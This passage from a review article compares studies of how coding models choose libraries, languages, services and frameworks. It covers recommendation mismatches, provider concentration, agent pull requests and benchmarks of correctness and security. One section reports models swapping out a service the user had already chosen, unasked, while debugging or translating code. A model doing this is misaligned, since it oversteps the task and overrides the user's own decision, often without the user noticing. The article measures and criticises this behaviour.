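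Twist and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the experiment on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with three gentler prompts. One made the external library optional, one didn't mention libraries, and one asked for the standard library only "unless strictly necessary". Under the first two, the models still imported the same few libraries about as often, and some of those libraries more often. The third prompt clearly reduced imports, but the libraries the models still imported came from the same set.

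This is good evidence that the instruction did not create the preference for NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, at least in two of the eight models. The 45% figure still depends on the strict prompt, because the repeat experiment's results show how often the models imported each library but not how often those imports departed from the reference solutions.

### Programming languages, and advice that the code doesn't follow

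The same team also let the models choose the programming language. On short tasks from six benchmarks, they used Python for 90% to 97% of tasks, depending on the model. Python is a reasonable default for short exercises, so the team also wrote five project requests for which compiled languages such as C++ and Rust are usually a better fit. These included a web server for many simultaneous requests, a library for parallel processing and a trading platform with very short delays. Across the 40 combinations of eight models and five projects, Python was the most common language in 23, JavaScript was the most common in 8, and no model used Rust.

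The team then asked the models to rank the best languages for each project. Only 7 of the 40 top recommendations matched the language the model had used most. The mismatch was starkest for the trading platform, where seven models recommended C++ first and the eighth recommended Rust, but seven of the eight used Python most often.

To compare whole rankings, Twist and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of items that stand in the same order in both rankings (C) and the pairs in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

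$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's τ runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. For the web server, GPT-4o-mini recommended Go first, JavaScript third and Python eighth, but most often wrote JavaScript, then Python, then Go. Of the three pairs these languages form, one keeps its order and two are reversed, so τ is −1/3. The study also included languages that a model recommended but never used, counted them as tied for last place, and used a version of τ that allows for ties.

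None of the 40 language comparisons showed a statistically significant correlation, and only 9 of the 40 library comparisons did. The paper concludes that models do not follow their own recommendations. That conclusion is too strong for libraries, because the test is weak when a model uses only one or two items and all the others tie. For the database project, all eight models ranked SQLAlchemy, a database library, first and used it in at least 99% of their programs, yet none of the eight correlations was significant. For the web server, seven of the eight models mostly used the library they had ranked first. The mismatch for languages is real, but the count of 7 in 40 is better evidence of it than the correlations are.

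Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap for online services. They asked seven models to rank service providers for a job and compared the answers with the providers that appeared in the models' code. The two rankings had a significant positive correlation in only 8.1% of cases. Since this test also relies on rankings, it may understate agreement on the top-ranked providers.

Models use the language they rank highest more often when the prompt asks them to reason about the choice first. Twist and colleagues added one of three instructions to the project requests: to think step by step about the language, to double-check the choice, or to list the best languages and then choose from the list. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder mostly used their top-ranked language in 23 of 30 cases, compared with 3 of 10 under the original prompt. When GPT-4o-mini had to make a list first,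 the share of trading platforms it wrote in C++ rose from 0% to 100%. The model could therefore use this information, but did not when the prompt only asked for code. Raising the temperature had much less effect. Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote the trading platform in Python every time at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

### How concentrated the choice of services is

Choosing a service can have larger consequences than choosing between two free packages, because a service may require an account, a contract and monthly payments. The provider-bias study by Zhang and colleagues covers both kinds of choice, since its "providers" include companies and the makers of free libraries. The study grew out of the speech-recognition program that Gemini rewrote around a Google service. Its 17,014 prompts span 30 scenarios, such as sending email, translating text and hosting in the cloud. The seven models it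 tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

In one part of the study, the models wrote programs from scratch. To measure how unevenly they used the providers in each scenario, the team calculated the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

$$GI = \frac{2}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here n is the number of providers that appeared in the models' answers for the scenario, xᵢ is the number of programs that used provider i, with providers ranked from least to most used, and T is the total of the xᵢ. Suppose that 100 programs use five providers 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 times. The sum of i × xᵢ is 2 + 6 + 15 + 40 + 400 = 463, so the index is 2 × 463/(5 × 100) − 6/5, or 0.65. If each provider appeared 20 times, the index would be 0.

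The paper gives the maximum as 1, for a model that always uses the same provider. By the formula, the maximum is actually (n − 1)/n for n providers, which is 0.8 for five and 0.95 for twenty. Scenarios with many rarely used providers can therefore score higher, so scores are only roughly comparable between scenarios.

The median was 0.80, and the averages for the seven models ranged only from 0.77 to 0.82. Speech recognition was the most concentrated scenario, with an average of 0.91, and more than 78% of the programs for it used Google. The models differed more in some scenarios. For marketing emails, GPT-4o used SMTP, the standard protocol for sending mail, in 80% of its programs, while Llama 3.1 405B used it in 20%.

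Human programmers may be just as concentrated on the same few providers, so a high Gini index is not in itself evidence of bias. A comparison with actual use is more informative, and the paper makes one for cloud hosting. Amazon held 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. Amazon's services appeared in more than 30% of the generated programs, in line with its share, but Azure's appeared in only 2%. The paper points out that the programs were in Python, and Microsoft's customers may be more likely to work in other languages such as C#, which weakens the comparison.

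### Do models keep the service in the user's code?

In the larger part of the study, every prompt contained a program that already used a particular service. The user asked the model to debug it, translate it into Java, add unit tests, add a feature or remove dead code (lines that have no effect). None of the prompts asked for a different service. The modification ratio is the percentage of answers in which the model replaced the service anyway:

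$$MR = \frac{N_m}{N} \times 100\%$$

Zhang and colleagues found that models replaced the user's choice in 11,582 of 571,057 answers (2.0%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often (3.9%), and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B least often (1.4%).

If each request carried an independent 2% risk that the model would replace the user's chosen service, the chance of at least one replacement in 100 requests would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. However, the risk depends heavily on the request. It was only 0.3% when the user asked for unit tests or a new feature, because the model could add to the existing code without changing it. Translation and debugging had the highest rates, and often led the models to restructure the whole program. Models replaced the user's service in 12.1% of answers about data visualisation, where many free libraries can do the job, and in 0.1% of answers about container orchestration,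 which means managing programs across many machines.

The paper's data only partly support its explanation that these replacements result from a preference for certain providers. Google was the most common replacement, but it accounted for only 14.9% of cases. The rest were spread across many providers, and their distribution was not significantly related to which providers the models favoured when writing from scratch. The share that went to Google was higher for Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's own model, reaching 22.5% in the 15 scenarios that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all serve. Many of the other replacements look like a side effect of rewriting more than the task required.

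Two of the paper's examples show how hard it can be to judge a replacement. In the first, a program that translated text with an IBM service was missing one line. Asked to debug it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went far beyond a repair and wrote a new program around Google's translation and speech services. But the prompt had described an application that "listens to user input", while the original code only read typed text, so the model may have rewritten the program to fit the description.

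In the second, GPT-4o had to remove dead code from a program that compressed images, and it also removed a call to Google Cloud. The program used the cloud service only to derive a quality setting from the image's colours, which made little sense. Pillow, a free imaging library, did the compression, and GPT-4o kept it. The user hadn't asked for the call to be removed either, and the paper counts this as a loss of processing power, but few programmers would want the call back.

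These oddities arose because GPT-4o had generated the starting programs and the team did not check that they ran. Real code might give models more or fewer reasons to rewrite it.

People may not object when they read a program that contains a replacement. In one survey, 50 people with experience in research or software development read prompts paired with altered programs, and 87% of their votes rated the program an acceptable response. The paper concludes that they hadn't noticed the change, although some may have noticed it and not minded. When the researchers pointed out the replacement in the speech-recognition program, 66% of participants considered it unnecessary and 60% felt that it undermined their right to choose.

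### Instructions that prevent replacement, and some that backfire

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an added instruction would make the models keep the service. They used 200 prompts with code, and tried to include as many that had led to a replacement before as ones that had not. The baseline is therefore much higher than 2%. The averages below give the seven models equal weight:

| Added instruction | Average modification ratio | Range across models |
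|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 25.3–38.6% |
| Think step by step | 26.8% | 17.8–34.6% |
| Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 41.3% | 33.9–49.7% |
| Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 43.6% | 35.8–51.3% |
| Answer quickly | 43.7% | 36.5–51.6% |
| Do not change the service in the code | 19.9% | 14.0–30.4% |
| Use this provider's service (named) | 10.0% | 3.3–15.4% |

Naming the service worked best and cut replacements by two thirds. A general appeal to fairness increased replacements for every model, perhaps because it mentions neither the code nor the service and so gives the model no reason to keep either. An instruction to answer quickly had about the same effect, so the increase may have little to do with fairness.

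The improvements are probably slightly overstated. The baseline appears to come from the original run, and the team chose many of the prompts because they had produced a replacement in that run. Some of those replacements would have been partly due to chance, so sending the same prompts again unchanged would probably have produced fewer. This can't explain the whole difference between the two instructions about the service, since both used the same prompts.

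For programs written from scratch, the only instruction that made the choice of providers noticeably more even was to write five versions of the program, each with a different service. This lowered the average Gini index from 0.86 to 0.76, but it leaves the user with five programs to read and pay for.

### What coding agents do in existing projects

These studies used single requests, often for a standalone program. An agent working in a repository, however, can read which libraries the project already uses. Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project). Five agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, wrote them for 1,832 public repositories with more than 100 stars each.

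The agents added at least one import statement in 29.5% of the pull requests. In only 1.3% they added a new dependency, meaning a package that wasn't already on the project's list of required packages. They specified a version for 75% of the packages they added, which protects the project from unexpected changes in later releases. In C# the figure was only 47%.

| Language | Pull requests with a new import | Pull requests with a new dependency |
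|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| Python | 37.8% | 2.8% |
| Go | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| C# | 45.5% | 6.1% |

The figure for TypeScript and JavaScript seems too low. It represents 9 of 7,480 pull requests, and those nine added 95 packages, about ten each. That looks more like people starting new projects than making routine edits. The software searched for text patterns in the changed lines, so it may have missed single packages added to an existing list. The overall 1.3% could be too low for the same reason.

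The agents imported 3,988 different external packages, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the few dozen in the earlier study. The two numbers are hard to compare because the earlier one comes from 525 short Python tasks, and the later one from nearly two thousand projects in several languages, where the maintainers had already chosen most of the packages. The agents used 948 packages in Python alone. NumPy was among the ten most common, but it appeared in only 125 of the 1,914 Python pull requests that imported an external package. The variety comes at least partly from the projects themselves, which suggests that agents tend to follow a project's existing choices. The data don't include the users' requests, so they don't show how often a user had asked for a particular library. They also don't show whether agents add too few packages, because there is no established figure for how often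 a human programmer would add one in the same situation.

### What Claude Code chooses in a new project

In a new project, much of the stack (the languages, frameworks and services a program runs on) is still undecided. The most detailed results on newer models come from Amplifying (2026), a research company. It sells benchmarks that show makers of developer tools when coding agents choose their product and what the agents choose instead, so it benefits if vendors believe these choices matter. It has published its prompts, raw answers and code, so others can check the counts.

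Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran Claude Code in four small starter projects with three models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The prompts covered 20 categories of tool without naming any specific tool, such as "i need a database, what should i use". Of 2,430 answers, 2,073 contained an identifiable main choice. In some categories, the models nearly always chose the same tool. GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests after each change, made up 94% of the choices in its category, and the payment service Stripe made up 91% in its own.

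The newer models sometimes chose recent tools over the older, established ones that the models of 2024 had seemed to favour. In the project built on the web framework Next.js, Sonnet 4.5 chose the database library Prisma in 79% of its answers and the more recent Drizzle in 21%, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. Each percentage is based on at most 15 answers, but the shift is too large to be due to chance alone. Newer training data may explain it.

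Each category had five differently worded prompts. On average, the top choice stayed the same for 76% of the wordings. It changed for the other 24%, but much of that was random variation between runs. When Ong and Vikati sent the identical prompt three times, all three answers agreed in 73% of cases, two agreed in 25%, and all differed in 2.5%, so two answers to the same prompt would differ about 19% of the time. The 24% and 19% figures measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that rewording made little difference on average.

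Wording clearly changed the choice of package manager, the tool that downloads and installs libraries. Identical prompts gave the same answer all three times in 93% of cases, but only three of the five wordings led to the same top choice. For real-time features, identical prompts gave the same answer all three times in only 40% of cases, so any effect of wording would be hard to detect.

A Claude model also extracted the main choice from each answer for the counts. In a manual check of 50 extractions, about 85% were accurate. That is reliable enough to show differences like the one between Prisma and Drizzle, but not gaps of a few points.

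### More custom code, and different winners in different stacks

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the prompts with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The main change was in how often the agent wrote its own code in place of an existing tool:

| Model | Custom code as a share of identified choices |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% |
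| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% |

The February report gives slightly lower figures for the first three models, such as 9.5% for Sonnet 4.5, because it divides by all answers, including those with no identifiable choice. The trend doesn't depend on this difference, and it was strongest for caches, which store results so that a program needn't compute or download them again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did in 57% of its answers. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had similar results, so the trend is probably not peculiar to one model. But the runs took place months apart, so changes to the Claude Code software or its built-in instructions could have contributed.

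The overall share of answers with custom code also depends on the questions. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) used 12 mostly different categories, including access permissions and rate limits. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote custom code in 33% of its answers, and Codex in 28%.

With Fable 5, the most common choice differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories, so a single ranking of the model's preferences would hide these differences. Some are trivial, such as the agent choosing Vitest to test the JavaScript projects and pytest to test the Python one, since neither tool works in the other language. Others reflect what the project already had. To send email, the agent used the service Resend in 86% of its answers for the Next.js project, but mostly wrote its own code for the Python project, which had a server that could send mail directly. It also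 always chose different sets of ready-made buttons and forms for two projects that both used React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces.

Recommendations also depend on the agent. Codex and Claude Code had the same top choice in 7 of the 12 categories, and in six of those it was custom code. Two of the largest differences involved tools owned by the agents' makers. Claude Code recommended Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, in 63% of the relevant answers, compared with 13% for Codex. Codex recommended Statsig, a product for feature flags that OpenAI had bought, in 27% of answers, and Claude Code never recommended it.

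Amplifying notes that these are only correlations, and that the amount of documentation or training data could produce the same pattern. The dates are also evidence against a simple explanation for Bun, because the training data for Opus 4.6 end in August 2025, before the purchase, according to the July report. Later adjustments to the model or the agent's built-in instructions could still have played a part.

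The language a user writes in, such as English or Chinese, may also affect which tools a model chooses. In a later comparison of Claude with the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, Amplifying found that the same questions led to different tool choices in the two languages.

### When a popular default helps and when it costs

Twist and colleagues point out that popular libraries tend to have active maintainers, that code built on them is more likely to run, and that other programmers can read it. For someone who wants a quick plot, Matplotlib is a sensible choice even if Plotly is growing faster. If NumPy is already installed, using it to compute an average has almost no downside.

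The drawbacks of a model's default choice are easiest to show when the request includes a requirement that the default meets poorly. The trading platform prompt, for example, specified short delays, and the models themselves ranked C++ or Rust above Python. The evidence against pandas or Flask is weaker, since nobody showed that the programs would have been better with Polars or FastAPI. But users still have to install and update a package they don't need, and it can introduce behaviour they never considered, such as NumPy's formula for the standard deviation.

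Both research groups also worry about a feedback loop in which models recommend what is already popular, people publish the resulting code, and later models learn from it. This is plausible, but neither study measured it. The move from Prisma to Drizzle shows that a default can change quickly.

Custom code avoids the dependency and leaves the user with more code to maintain. A simple cache might look like this:

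```python
cache = {}

def exchange_rate(currency):
    if currency not in cache:
        cache[currency] = download_rate(currency)
    return cache[currency]
```

This works while only one copy of the program is running. A busy website may run several copies, each with its own `cache`, and then two visitors can see different exchange rates at once. A test that starts a single copy would not reveal the problem. Redis, a separate program that all the copies can share, avoids this problem. All 16 caches Fable 5 wrote came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement, so a user who reads the notes knows when to switch. Amplifying considers a home-made cache fine but advises a second look at home-made login systems, which made up 64% of Fable 5's choices in that category.

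The case for popular defaults doesn't justify replacing a service the user has already chosen. The user may have picked it for its price, because of an existing contract, or because the rest of the project depends on it, and these reasons may not be visible in the code. A model can mention a better option and leave the decision to the user.

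## Does naming a different library or framework change whether the code works?

A model may know one library much better than another, so the same request could produce working code with one library and broken code with the other. Comparing a model's benchmark scores across libraries doesn't always show whether this happens, because many benchmarks give each library its own tasks, and a lower score may only mean that those tasks were harder.

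Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, whichever library it uses. If 80% of the tasks for library A are easy, the model scores 82% on them. If only 30% of the tasks for library B are easy, it scores 62%. The scores differ by 20 points even though the library had no effect. Statisticians call this a confound, because two possible causes, the library and the task difficulty, change together.

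### When each library has its own tasks

Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSEffi-Bench*, tested 16 models on 1,000 data-science tasks adapted from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Each task comes from a post about making code run faster, and the original question determines which library the task counts towards. A program passes if its output agrees with a human-checked solution on every test and no test takes longer than five seconds. These are the pass rates of five models, with numbers of tasks worked out from the published percentages:

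| Model | NumPy (388 tasks) | pandas (317) | Polars (62) | PyTorch (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 65.3% | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.4% | 58.0% | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.9% | 59.6% | 72.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.5% | 54.9% | 46.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 40.7% | 31.5% | 14.5% | 35.3% |

All 16 models did better on the NumPy tasks than on the pandas tasks. Pandas may be harder for models to use, or people may ask harder questions about it, and the scores can't show which.

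The Polars column is more informative because the models' results diverge. The four closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic all scored higher on Polars than on pandas, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, scored less than half as high on Polars as on pandas. Every model faced the same tasks, so a difference in difficulty alone would not readily explain the reversal. A plausible explanation is that Polars is the newer library and the older model saw little Polars code in training. However, with only 62 tasks, a pass rate of about 70% has a margin of error of roughly 11 points in either direction, so the 7-point gap between GPT-5.4's scores on the two libraries could easily be chance.

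Choices within a library can also affect whether a program is usable, even if its output is right. Gong and colleagues give this pandas example, which computes a running maximum for each group of rows:

```python
df.groupby("k").cummax()
df.groupby("k").apply(lambda g: g.cummax())
```

The two lines produce the same output, but the second is about ten times slower because Python calls a function separately for every group. Across the benchmark, the slowest correct program for a typical task took 14.5 times as long as the fastest. With SciPy, a library for scientific computing, code was most often slow because models built a calculation from basic steps when the library had a single fast function for it. With PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and with Polars, they often used tools with more overhead than a small job needed. A test on a small file would not reveal either problem.

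The same confound affects benchmarks of web frameworks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on work in real web projects, and it takes the tasks for each framework from different repositories. A gap between its scores for FastAPI (Python) and Spring Boot (Java) would partly reflect differences between the projects.

### The same web application in 14 frameworks

Vero and colleagues (2025) removed this confound in *BaxBench* by asking models for the same programs in every framework. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, each describing a backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. One backend converts PDF files to text, and another handles logins. A model writes each backend in 14 frameworks across six programming languages, which makes 392 tasks.

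The prompt specifies the web addresses the backend must respond to, the data it must accept and what it must return. The benchmark runs the program and sends it ordinary web requests. The requests don't depend on the framework, so one set of tests works for all 14. A program that passes these functional tests counts as correct. The benchmark then attacks it, for instance by entering a database command where the program expects a name, or by asking for a file outside the permitted folder. If no attack succeeds, the program counts as correct and secure. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a program that survives may have weaknesses the benchmark didn't test for, so the security scores are upper limits.

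The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. Vero and colleagues also found that models did worse on both correctness and security in less popular frameworks. The scenarios were identical across frameworks, so harder scenarios can't explain the difference.

Popularity may not explain the difference. A less common framework may also require more code for the same job or have thinner documentation, and moving from a Python framework to one in Go changes the language too. Comparing FastAPI with Flask, both in Python, comes closer to isolating the effect of the framework.

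Comparing two runs shows the effect of a framework only if everything else about the runs matches. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports BaxBench runs in FastAPI and Flask. In one FastAPI run, 26 of the 28 programs passed the functional tests, compared with 19 in a Flask run. But the FastAPI programs came from a model called directly with no security reminder, while the Flask programs came from an agent with access to a database of security requirements. The difference of seven programs therefore can't be attributed to the framework.

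Models have improved a great deal since the first results. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) reran the 28 scenarios after correcting two faulty tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct programs for 81% of the tasks, and programs that were both correct and secure for 60%. The 60% figure excludes attacks that overload the server, because those often exploited limits the task had not specified. Both figures are averages over the 14 frameworks, so they don't show whether models now do as well with the less popular frameworks as with the popular ones.

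The team also used models to generate 40 new scenarios, with tests and attacks. Sonnet 4.5's code was correct on 83% of these tasks but both correct and secure on only 36%. On the ten scenarios with the most web addresses to handle, its code still passed the functional tests on 83% of tasks, but the share that was both correct and secure fell to 25%.

An agent can run its program and repair it, which should help with mistakes in an unfamiliar framework. On the original BaxBench tests, GPT-5 was correct on 57% of tasks when it had to answer in one go and on 74% when it worked as an agent in Codex. The prompts mentioned security in both set-ups, but only the agent was told to write its own tests. Sonnet 4.5's correctness hardly changed, from 80% in one go to 81% in Claude Code. Its share of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 70% to 54%, so being able to run code doesn't guarantee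 safer code.

Some failures on BaxBench may have nothing to do with frameworks. *SecPI* (2026) reports very low scores for several reasoning models that were otherwise good at writing code, and suggests that the task's unusual format may be responsible. The model gets a formal specification and has to produce the whole program in one answer. This format could lower scores in every framework, but it doesn't by itself explain why the less popular ones do worse.

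### Tests can favour one framework's habits

Web frameworks have defaults, just as NumPy and pandas do. If a request contains text where the program expects a number, FastAPI responds with error code 422 by default, while a programmer using Flask would often choose 400. Both codes mean that the request was faulty, so either program is correct if the task doesn't specify a code. A test that accepts only 400 would fail the FastAPI program for following its framework's default. To avoid this, *AutoBaxBuilder* generates tests that accept any code in the right category.

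Some influence of the framework remains. The pipeline develops its tests by trying them on sample programs, which were normally in FastAPI. As a check, von Arx and colleagues generated the tests for the BaxBench scenarios twice more, using sample programs in Fastify, a JavaScript framework, and Gin, a Go framework. They then scored the same finished programs with all three sets of tests:

| Framework of the sample programs | Sonnet 4.5: correct | Sonnet 4.5: correct and secure | Gemini 3 Pro: correct | Gemini 3 Pro: correct and secure |
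|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 81% | 44% | 74% | 43% |
| Fastify | 87% | 44% | 82% | 42% |
| Gin | 82% | 48% | 82% | 52% |

The programs never changed, but Gemini 3 Pro's scores moved by up to 10 points. Von Arx and colleagues consider the influence marginal because the ranking of the models stayed stable. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a gap of a few points between frameworks is less convincing, since changing the tests can move a score by that much. The team doesn't report a second set of tests made with FastAPI, so some of the variation may also come from generating the tests afresh.

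Human test writers make mistakes with libraries too. One BaxBench scenario asks for an animation in which each frame lasts a given time. The test read the duration with an imaging library whose documentation gave the unit as seconds, but the library returned milliseconds. The test therefore failed nearly all the programs that set the duration correctly and passed a few that set it wrongly.

### The same agent in ten frameworks

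Ahmed and Deshpande (2026), in *Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention*, also kept the task fixed. They compared ten frameworks for building AI agents, which handle jobs such as calling a model and connecting it to tools. Three coding assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor) had to write the same agent in each framework. The agent reads the structure of a database and links its tables to a standard catalogue of verbs and their meanings. An `Orders` table, for example, corresponds to ordering and shipping. The researchers chose an obscure task so that the assistants couldn't have memorised a solution.

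With the framework Agno, 72% of the programs ran and produced valid output, compared with 61% for Pydantic AI. The study's main score combines this pass rate with similarity to a human-written version. Agno had the highest combined score, 0.55, and DSPy the lowest, 0.07. Programs can work without closely resembling the human version. Most of the Pydantic AI programs worked, although they resembled it less than the programs for most other frameworks did.

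Ahmed and Deshpande attribute DSPy's result to its unusual concepts, which they believe are rare in training data. But DSPy also required more code for the same agent. The human-written version took 88 lines in DSPy, compared with 52 in Pydantic AI and 54 in Agno, and DSPy had no built-in support for the standard that connected the agent to its tools. More code means more opportunities for error, even for someone who knows the framework perfectly. The distinction may not matter to a user choosing a framework, since the program is more likely to fail either way, but it does affect the remedy, because better documentation would help with unfamiliar concepts but wouldn't supply a missing feature.

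They also report a correlation of 0.576 between similarity to the human version and the pass rate. If each of the ten frameworks counts as one data point, the p-value is about 0.08, so this is weak evidence of a relationship at best.

### Moving working code to another library

Programmers sometimes name a new library because they want to replace the old one throughout a project. In *Using LLMs for Library Migration*, Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024 on 314 replacements that developers had made in Python projects. The prompt contained the old code, the names of both libraries and an instruction not to change anything else. The team compared each result with the developers' version and checked by hand whether any differences were valid alternatives.

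GPT-4o made at least one correct change in 94% of the migrations, but got everything right in only 57%. The gap is mostly a matter of arithmetic. The 314 migrations required 2,910 separate changes, or about nine each. GPT-4o also happened to get 94% of these individual changes right. If a migration needs nine changes and each has an independent 94% chance of being correct, the chance that all nine are correct is

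$$0.94^9 \approx 0.57$$

The exact match is partly luck, because real migrations vary in size. If half of them needed one change and half needed 17, the average would still be nine, but the expected share of perfect migrations would be about 64%. The calculation still shows that a model that is nearly always right about a single line can make errors in almost half of its migrations.

A model also completes more migrations perfectly when its errors are concentrated in a few of them. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini both got 89% of the individual changes right, but GPT-4o mini completed 49% of the migrations perfectly and Llama only 26%.

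One of the examples in the paper replaces requests, a library for fetching web pages, with aiohttp, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a response. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
import requests

def send(url):
    return requests.post(url).text
```

```python
import aiohttp

async def send(url):
    async with aiohttp.ClientSession() as session:
        async with session.post(url) as response:
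            return await response.text()
```

Because the new function is asynchronous, any code that calls `send(url)` now has to use `await send(url)`, and the function containing that call usually has to become `async` too. So a single library name can require changes in lines that don't mention the library. In the paper's example, the model handled most of this correctly but wrote `get` where the original had `post`. The result is valid aiohttp code that sends the wrong kind of request, and a static analyser that checks only whether functions exist would miss the error.

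All three models had the most trouble when the new library needed an argument in a different form, such as another type or value. Where the projects had suitable tests, 64% of GPT-4o's migrations passed the same tests as the developer's version, compared with 52% for GPT-4o mini and 36% for Llama. The models are now two years old. The projects were public, so the models may have seen some of the developers' solutions in training, which would raise these pass rates.

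### Adding a list of packages to the prompt

In a migration, the library name is an instruction. A user can also mention libraries merely as background, by listing the packages available to the program. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, isolated the effect of such a list with a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several changes. Their prompts could include five optional parts:

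- two examples of input and output
- an instruction to think step by step
- a persona, here a developer who follows good practice
- the function's signature, meaning its name and parameters
- the list of packages

Each part is either present or absent, so every task has 2⁵ = 32 versions of its prompt. The 221 Python tasks give 7,072 prompts in total. Each task's 32 versions form 16 pairs that differ only in whether they include the list of packages. The team sent each prompt three times to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral Small, all models from 2024.

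The list had no statistically significant effect on correctness for any of the three models. The signature had the clearest benefit, since it shows the model how other code will call the function. Overall, the differences were modest, with GPT-4o's pass@1 ranging from 47.1% for the worst of the 32 versions to 57.5% for the best. For GPT-4o, the list alone was among the worst versions, but combining the signature with the list and step-by-step thinking was marginally better than using the signature alone.

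The result doesn't show that library names are harmless in general. The list came from the original project's imports, so the packages it named were already appropriate, and nobody swapped one library for a rival. The list was also unlikely to help with most of the tasks. Only 19 of the 221 functions belong to the category that mainly needs public packages, while 144 depend on other code in the same class, file or project, which a list of package names doesn't describe.

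The wording of the package list also mattered. Khojah and colleagues first wrote "The function uses the following packages", and the models then made errors by using the wrong ones. Some packages were listed only because other parts of the file needed them. The team reduced the problem by saying instead that the function had access to the packages but did not necessarily use them, and the experiment measured the effect of this milder wording. Users who paste their whole list of installed packages could easily cause the same errors if they imply that the program should use them all.

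### Unfamiliar and obsolete libraries

Some of the programs in that experiment failed to import a package even though the prompt had listed it. Khojah and colleagues inspected five such cases and found that the package was local to the project or otherwise unfamiliar to the model, which had invented functions for it. Five cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they illustrate why a name alone may not be enough. The name of an internal company package called `salesdata` suggests that it loads sales figures, but without the package's documentation or source code, a model can only guess whether the function is `load`, `read` or `get_sales`.

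Obsolete libraries pose the opposite problem, because the model may know them very well from old code. Lin, Liu and Bao (2026), in *Can LLMs Keep Up with Library Changes?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 667 Stack Overflow questions. The original answers had each used one of 20 libraries that developers have since tended to replace. Although the prompt asked for a function that was "secure, popular, and up-to-date", the models often used the old library when the question named it. They chose suitable replacements more often when the question described only the task.

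This comparison is also confounded, because the 243 questions in which the user named the old library are different from the 424 in which they didn't, and may be harder to answer without that library. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the prompt itself. When the researchers added that the library was deprecated or suggested modern alternatives, all five models chose appropriate libraries significantly more often.

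Lin and colleagues measured which library the code imported, and the consequences of a bad choice vary. Python 3.12 removed two of the 20, the modules `imp` and `distutils`, so a program that relies on Python to supply them crashes on import. `pickle`, which saves Python objects to a file, still works, but it is on the list because opening a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code. A program that uses it may pass every functional test and be safe with the user's own files. The time-zone package `pytz` also still works, although Python now has a built-in replacement. The sample prompt that Khojah and colleagues print includes it among the packages available to the function.

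The models did better at replacing libraries that had long been unmaintained than ones that had security problems or better alternatives. Their training data may have contained more examples of the replacement when the old library had been out of use for years. A model can use a current library but call an outdated function in it, particularly if the surrounding code uses outdated functions too.

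### What a fair comparison of pandas and Polars would need

None of these experiments gave a current model the same data task once with pandas and once with Polars, or the same neural network once with PyTorch and once with TensorFlow or JAX, two other libraries for machine learning. Asking for both versions is easy, but the libraries' defaults make it harder to write a fair test. Take a request for total sales by region:

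```python
df.groupby("region")["sales"].sum()                 # pandas
df.group_by("region").agg(pl.col("sales").sum())    # Polars
```

When grouping rows by region, pandas by default sorts the regions and drops rows where the region is missing. Polars guarantees no particular order and puts rows with a missing region in a separate group. If the expected answer came from a pandas program, a strict test would fail the Polars version even though the request specified neither detail. The test should ignore the order, and the prompt should state what to do about missing regions.

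The machine-learning libraries also have different defaults for the standard deviation. PyTorch uses the sample formula, like pandas, while TensorFlow's `reduce_std` and JAX's `jnp.std` use the population formula, like NumPy.

The experiments also don't compare functional and imperative style on matched tasks. Imperative code changes stored values step by step, whereas functional code computes new values and leaves the old ones alone. The choice isn't always independent of the library:

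```python
x[0] = 1              # works for a NumPy array or PyTorch tensor
x = x.at[0].set(1)    # the JAX equivalent
```

JAX arrays can't be changed in place, so code that tries to do this raises an error. A model that writes JAX code as if it were NumPy would therefore produce a broken program, and a comparison of the two libraries would count it as a JAX failure. To measure the effect of style separately, the experimenter would have to use one library that allows both changing an array in place and creating an updated copy, and ask for each in turn.

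## Does code already in view change what the model writes next?

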